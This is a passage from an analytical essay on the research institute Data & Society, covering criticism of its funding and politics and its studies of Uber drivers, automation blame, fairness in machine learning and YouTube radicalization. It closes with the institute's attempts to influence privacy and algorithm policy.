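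Foundations steer research too, and there is more direct evidence of it. MacArthur's $875,000 grant was meant to help create policies "supportive of enacting Connected Learning", an approach to education developed through MacArthur's own grants. A researcher on that project could report whether or not privacy rules got in the way of connected learning, but the project was based on the assumption that connected learning was worth having.

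The idea for the other MacArthur grant, which funded Tim Hwang's project on intelligent systems, may well have come from the institute itself. Data & Society included the project in the list of fellows it published in June 2014, three months before it announced the money, although the institute and MacArthur were probably talking by then.

Some critics thought no safeguard was enough. Yochai Benkler of Harvard, whom Williams quotes, argued that a university abandons its central role if it takes a firm's money to study the ethics of that firm's core business. Magnus Rattray of Manchester University told a conference that he would rather the companies paid tax and governments funded the research (Times Higher Education, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, April 2019). In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared the companies with the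 tobacco industry, but asked universities to discuss what conditions to put on the money. By Benkler's standard, Data & Society was at fault in its first years insofar as it studied Microsoft's main business, and its position improved when the grants ended. Its statement does not specify whether the institute or Microsoft ended them.

### The charge of political bias

Another criticism concerns the foundations' politics. InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a profile from about 2022 on a conservative site, calls the institute left-of-center and says it promotes censorship of online speech and applies critical race theory to technology. The profile points to funders such as Ford and the Open Society Foundations, Haven's former employer, and to research on misinformation that deals almost entirely with the far right.

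Several of InfluenceWatch's examples date from after 2019. The main one from the early years is a January 2017 essay by Alice Marwick on the institute's blog. According to InfluenceWatch, Marwick feared that defending free speech above all other values might help white nationalists, and thought the United States could learn from Canadian and British law. That is an argument for tighter limits on speech, and "censorship" is a hostile term for it. The essay also gave only one writer's view, on a blog that collected work from the institute's wider network.

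The description "left-of-center" is easier to support. MacArthur wrote when it made its 2016 grant that the institute took no particular position on the issues it studied and worked to ensure informed debate. But in its report for 2018 and 2019, the institute listed a "desire to challenge existing power relations" among its values, and Haven wrote that its work was "about power". Those are open political commitments, closer to the outlook of Ford and Open Society than to that of conservative donors. They do not show that the research was wrong. As with Microsoft, they more likely affected which subjects the institute chose, and a project on misinformation from the left would have been a useful test of that.

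The institute did not adopt a formal gift acceptance policy until January 2020, after this period had ended. Under the policy, staff examine a donor's ethics, the other groups it supports, its commitment to diversity and any conditions on the gift, and they turn down donors who might seem to influence the work. The policy also requires every donor to support the institute's values, including equity, so it protects better against corporate pressure than against a narrow political range of funders.

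## What did it study, and what influence did the work have?

In 2014 Data & Society's largest projects dealt with civil rights, research ethics, education and intelligent systems. By 2018 and 2019 it had four research tracks, on media manipulation, AI, labour and health. Its researchers gave others useful ways to describe automated systems and took part in several debates about law, but there is little evidence that they changed any law.

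### From the first projects to four tracks

Of the research tracks, the AI track can be traced most clearly to 2014. Tim Hwang's project on intelligent systems became the Intelligence and Autonomy initiative, which in 2017–2018 was part of a track on the "social impacts of AI". In its next report, Data & Society renamed the track AI on the Ground, which suited the method because researchers went to see AI systems in use. At family-owned farms and grocery stores, for example, they found that workers had to do extra and sometimes unexpected work to fit new technology into existing routines.

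By 2017, education, research ethics and civil rights had no research tracks of their own, but the other tracks addressed civil rights. The labour researchers concentrated on structural inequality. The health researchers asked whether precision medicine, which uses many kinds of data to tailor treatment to the individual, might discriminate against some patients.

Media manipulation was the newest of the four subjects. The team studied how propagandists exploit search engines, social media and journalists. One of its concepts was the "data void", a search term that brings up few good results, so anyone who publishes on it can control what people find. The team wrote three reports on such tactics for newsrooms. The institute doesn't explain in its annual reports why it took up the subject, but the 2016 US election is the most likely reason.

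### The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society

The Council was an early attempt to change the rules that researchers work under. The National Science Foundation (2014) funded it to bring several disciplines together and address ethical problems at the start of big data projects. Its members met for two years and commissioned teaching case studies. In May 2016 the institute published their conclusions in a white paper, *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* by Metcalf, Keller and boyd (2016).

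Their main finding was that research ethics no longer suited the research being done. In the United States, university review boards apply a federal regulation, the Common Rule, to studies of people. The rule exempted work on public data sets, on the assumption that information already public could do little further harm. Metcalf and colleagues argued that combining two harmless data sets can reveal something private, so regulators should ask how people will use the data. They also pointed out that the boards may consider only harm to individuals, which leaves out discrimination against a group.

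In 2014, Facebook and Cornell researchers published an experiment in which they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. They found that the emotional tone of what users saw slightly affected what they wrote. The users had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service. Some experts condemned the experiment, while others thought it was much like the testing internet companies do every day.

The Council's members disagreed about whether the Common Rule should cover data science at all. They did agree that being public was a poor test of whether data were safe, and said so in a formal comment to the Department of Health and Human Services, which was revising the rule. The government published the final version in January 2017 and kept an exemption for publicly available information, contrary to the Council's central point.

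### How Uber managed its drivers

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, asked how much control Uber had over drivers it described as entrepreneurs. From December 2014 to September 2015, they followed five online forums where drivers traded advice. They collected about 1,350 items, mostly forum posts, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They also examined the app's design and the messages Uber sent.

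They found that Uber managed drivers largely by controlling what information the app showed them. A driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the destination or the fare, and could lose access to the app for cancelling unprofitable trips. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the remaining $4, which left the driver at most $3.20 before paying for fuel and the car.

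Surge pricing, which raises fares where demand is high, was also less dependable for drivers than it looked. The price depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who went to a surge area might get a request from a cheaper area next to it. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge ended. Passengers did the work of supervisors by rating drivers, who generally had to keep an average of about 4.6 out of 5. Rosenblat and Stark concluded that these practices together created what most people would call a managed workforce.

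The study's main limitation is its sample. The researchers acknowledge that drivers who post in forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. The study is good evidence of rules that any driver could face, but not of how many drivers objected to them. In a survey that Uber commissioned in 2015, 85 percent of drivers gave flexibility as a major reason for the work. Both findings can be true, since drivers may choose when to work and still have little control over the work once the app is on.

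Rosenblat continued the research in her book *Uberland* (2018), for which she travelled more than 5,000 miles with drivers. This gave her far more than seven interviews, though still not a random sample. A grant from Microsoft Research had helped pay for the 2016 study, so Microsoft's money supported criticism of another technology company.

### Who takes the blame when automation fails?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who co-founded AI on the Ground, studied people who are blamed when machines they barely control fail. She posted a first version of *Moral Crumple Zones* in April 2016 and published the 2019 version (Elish, 2019). She took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compared what happened in well-known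 accidents with how officials and the press explained them. Her two main cases were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

Flight 447 was an Airbus, in which the pilots' commands pass through a computer. Normally the computer overrides any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed those readings, so it switched off, and so did the protection against stalling.

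One of the two junior pilots then pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

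French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots' role. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots made the fatal mistakes, but she argues that pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot lose the skills they need when it suddenly hands back control. Regulators certify an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so under that standard a failed handover can only be the pilot's fault.

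Elish also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than its operators. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The case helps show when operators are likely to be blamed, but Elish chose her cases to develop an idea, so they can't show how often this happens. She was also writing about public perceptions, mainly in America, not legal liability.

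A later court case tested Elish's idea. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while it was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The outcome is much what Elish would have expected, but the driver was not simply a scapegoat, because police thought she had probably been streaming a television show.

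### The traps in fair machine learning

Andrew Selbst, a postdoctoral scholar at the institute, made a related argument about fairness with boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi. By the time they published *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* in 2019, computer scientists had developed mathematical definitions of fairness and ways to make a program meet them. Selbst and his colleagues asked what goes wrong when people treat the program separately from its surroundings. They described five traps:

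- Framing: leaving out part of the system in which fairness matters.
- Portability: reusing a program in a setting it does not suit.
- Formalism: expecting a formula to capture everything that fairness means.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- Solutionism: forgetting that the best answer may not involve technology.

Software that scores defendants before trial illustrates the framing trap. A developer can compare its predictions with past cases and adjust it until the error rates are the same for Black and white defendants. But a judge decides whether to jail someone. Suppose the program wrongly labels 10 percent of the low-risk defendants in each group as high-risk. If judges act on that label for 90 percent of the Black defendants and 60 percent of the white ones, they wrongly jail 9 percent of low-risk Black defendants and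 6 percent of low-risk white ones. The court's decisions are then unequal even though the program passes its fairness test. To avoid the trap, the developer also has to study how judges use the labels.

The argument is conceptual and draws on social studies of technology. It isn't based on a sample, so it can't show how often developers fall into the traps or how much harm results. It is also easier to accept than to apply, because every model leaves something out, and the five traps are more useful for finding what a developer may have missed than for deciding when a model includes enough. Still, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian are computer scientists, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

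### Political influencers on YouTube

Rebecca Lewis's 2018 report, *Alternative Influence*, has been more controversial. Lewis studied how people used YouTube to promote far-right ideas. YouTube does not provide data on guests, so she went through video titles, and sometimes the videos, to record who appeared on whose channel between January 2017 and April 2018. She then did the same for each guest's own channel. She found about 65 people on 81 channels, with audiences from about 10,000 subscribers to about 2.5 million. The people ranged from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists, and shared an opposition to feminism, social justice movements and the left.

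Lewis found a dense network in which a viewer could move from mainstream to extreme content in a few steps. The psychologist Jordan Peterson, for instance, had never appeared with the white nationalist Richard Spencer, but both had appeared with the YouTuber Carl Benjamin. Lewis also described how the talk-show host Dave Rubin let a guest, Stefan Molyneux, present racist claims about intelligence as fact without seriously challenging him.

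Lewis mapped appearances rather than audiences, so the shared guests do not show that any viewer became more extreme. A guest may also appear on a show to argue with the host. Benjamin's link to Spencer, for example, was a debate about scientific racism in which Benjamin was nominally on the other side. Lewis knew some of the links were debates, but thought appearances more often signalled friendship or endorsement.

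Lewis writes in her summary that the network "facilitates radicalization", but later says that more research is needed to find out how far guest appearances radicalise viewers. Her direct evidence on this point is a few comments from viewers. CJR (2018), a journalism review, reported a stronger version of her claim, that the videos were a deliberate attempt to radicalise people. Lewis's map shows that viewers could move towards extreme content, but not whether they did.

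In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro and colleagues studied audiences to test the idea of "radicalization pathways", which they took from Lewis. They found that many people who commented on "alt-right" videos had previously commented on milder channels. This fits the idea that viewers were moving toward more extreme channels, but few viewers comment, and some may have held extreme views all along.

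Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, credited Lewis with a detailed description of the network but called the "radicalization pipeline" a narrative rather than a theory. They found that viewing of extreme-right videos had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote them. Lewis had therefore collected her data around the peak. The two accounts partly agree on causes. Munger and Phillips thought the main danger was the committed communities that form around creators, and Lewis had argued that the problem would persist even if YouTube removed its recommendations.

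Browsing records suggest that the audience was small and already interested. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen and colleagues examined records for 1,181 people. Only 15 percent watched a video from an "alternative" channel and 6 percent from an extremist one, and subscribers accounted for more than half the views of each type. This counts against the idea that YouTube was converting large numbers of casual viewers, but it doesn't show how the subscribers first found those channels. Lewis quotes a comment from a viewer who planned to subscribe to Molyneux after seeing him on Rubin's show.

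The most recent evidence links viewing to changes in attitude. For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later. They asked how willing people were to support illegal or violent action for their own side on issues such as abortion and immigration. They compared the viewing of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 whose views had changed little. The language in the videos the first group watched scored 6.8 percent higher for anger and 13 percent higher for grievance.

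That is an association in a small group, and it includes extremism of any political kind. The anger in the first group's viewing also fell by about 31 percent over the year, which is hard to reconcile with simple escalation. Chandio and Nithyanand found that creators mostly led their audiences, but that in the more extreme group, creators and audiences influenced each other's anger. Lewis had suggested something similar in 2018, describing how audiences pushed creators towards harder positions. None of these later studies directly tested her main idea, which would require following viewers from one guest appearance to the next.

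### Did the institute change any laws?

In 2017, Data & Society and fifteen scholars filed a brief in *Carpenter v. United States*, an important Supreme Court privacy case about whether police need a warrant to obtain records of where a person's phone has been. They argued that people cannot realistically do without a phone and so do not freely hand over their location. In its report for 2017–2018, the institute counted "adding legal and sociological arguments" to the case among its accomplishments.

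In June 2018 the court ruled by five votes to four that police generally need a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that carrying a phone is indispensable to taking part in modern society, which is close to the institute's argument. However, he was building on the court's 2014 decision about searching phones, and many other groups had filed briefs. The institute's claim is accurate as worded, because it did add arguments, but there is no good evidence that they affected the result.

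New York City had set up a task force to recommend how its agencies should use automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or assists official decisions. In 2019 Haven and Selbst, speaking for the institute, told a city council committee that the task force needed details of the systems in use and a process for consulting the public. The task force held public meetings that year but never received a full list of the systems, so the institute's clearest request, for access to information, was not met. The task force published general recommendations in November 2019, and the mayor created a post to oversee the city's algorithms.

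The institute had more direct contact with Congress, but its influence there is harder to judge. In 2018 its researchers presented at a briefing on algorithms for the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning Democrats, and wrote a primer on algorithmic accountability for it. Mutale Nkonde, a fellow of the institute, led the briefing. In 2019 Congresswoman Yvette Clarke and colleagues introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to check their algorithms for unfair or discriminatory results and correct them. Data & Society lists the briefing and the bill one after the other but doesn't say that the briefing led to the bill.

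Nkonde had also been a technology adviser to Clarke, so she may well have influenced the bill, though possibly through that role rather than the briefing. Selbst, one of the institute's researchers, and the legal scholar Margot Kaminski wrote in *The New York Times* about the shortcomings of proposed legislation of this kind. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2021. Clarke introduced new versions in 2022 and 2023, which also failed to pass.
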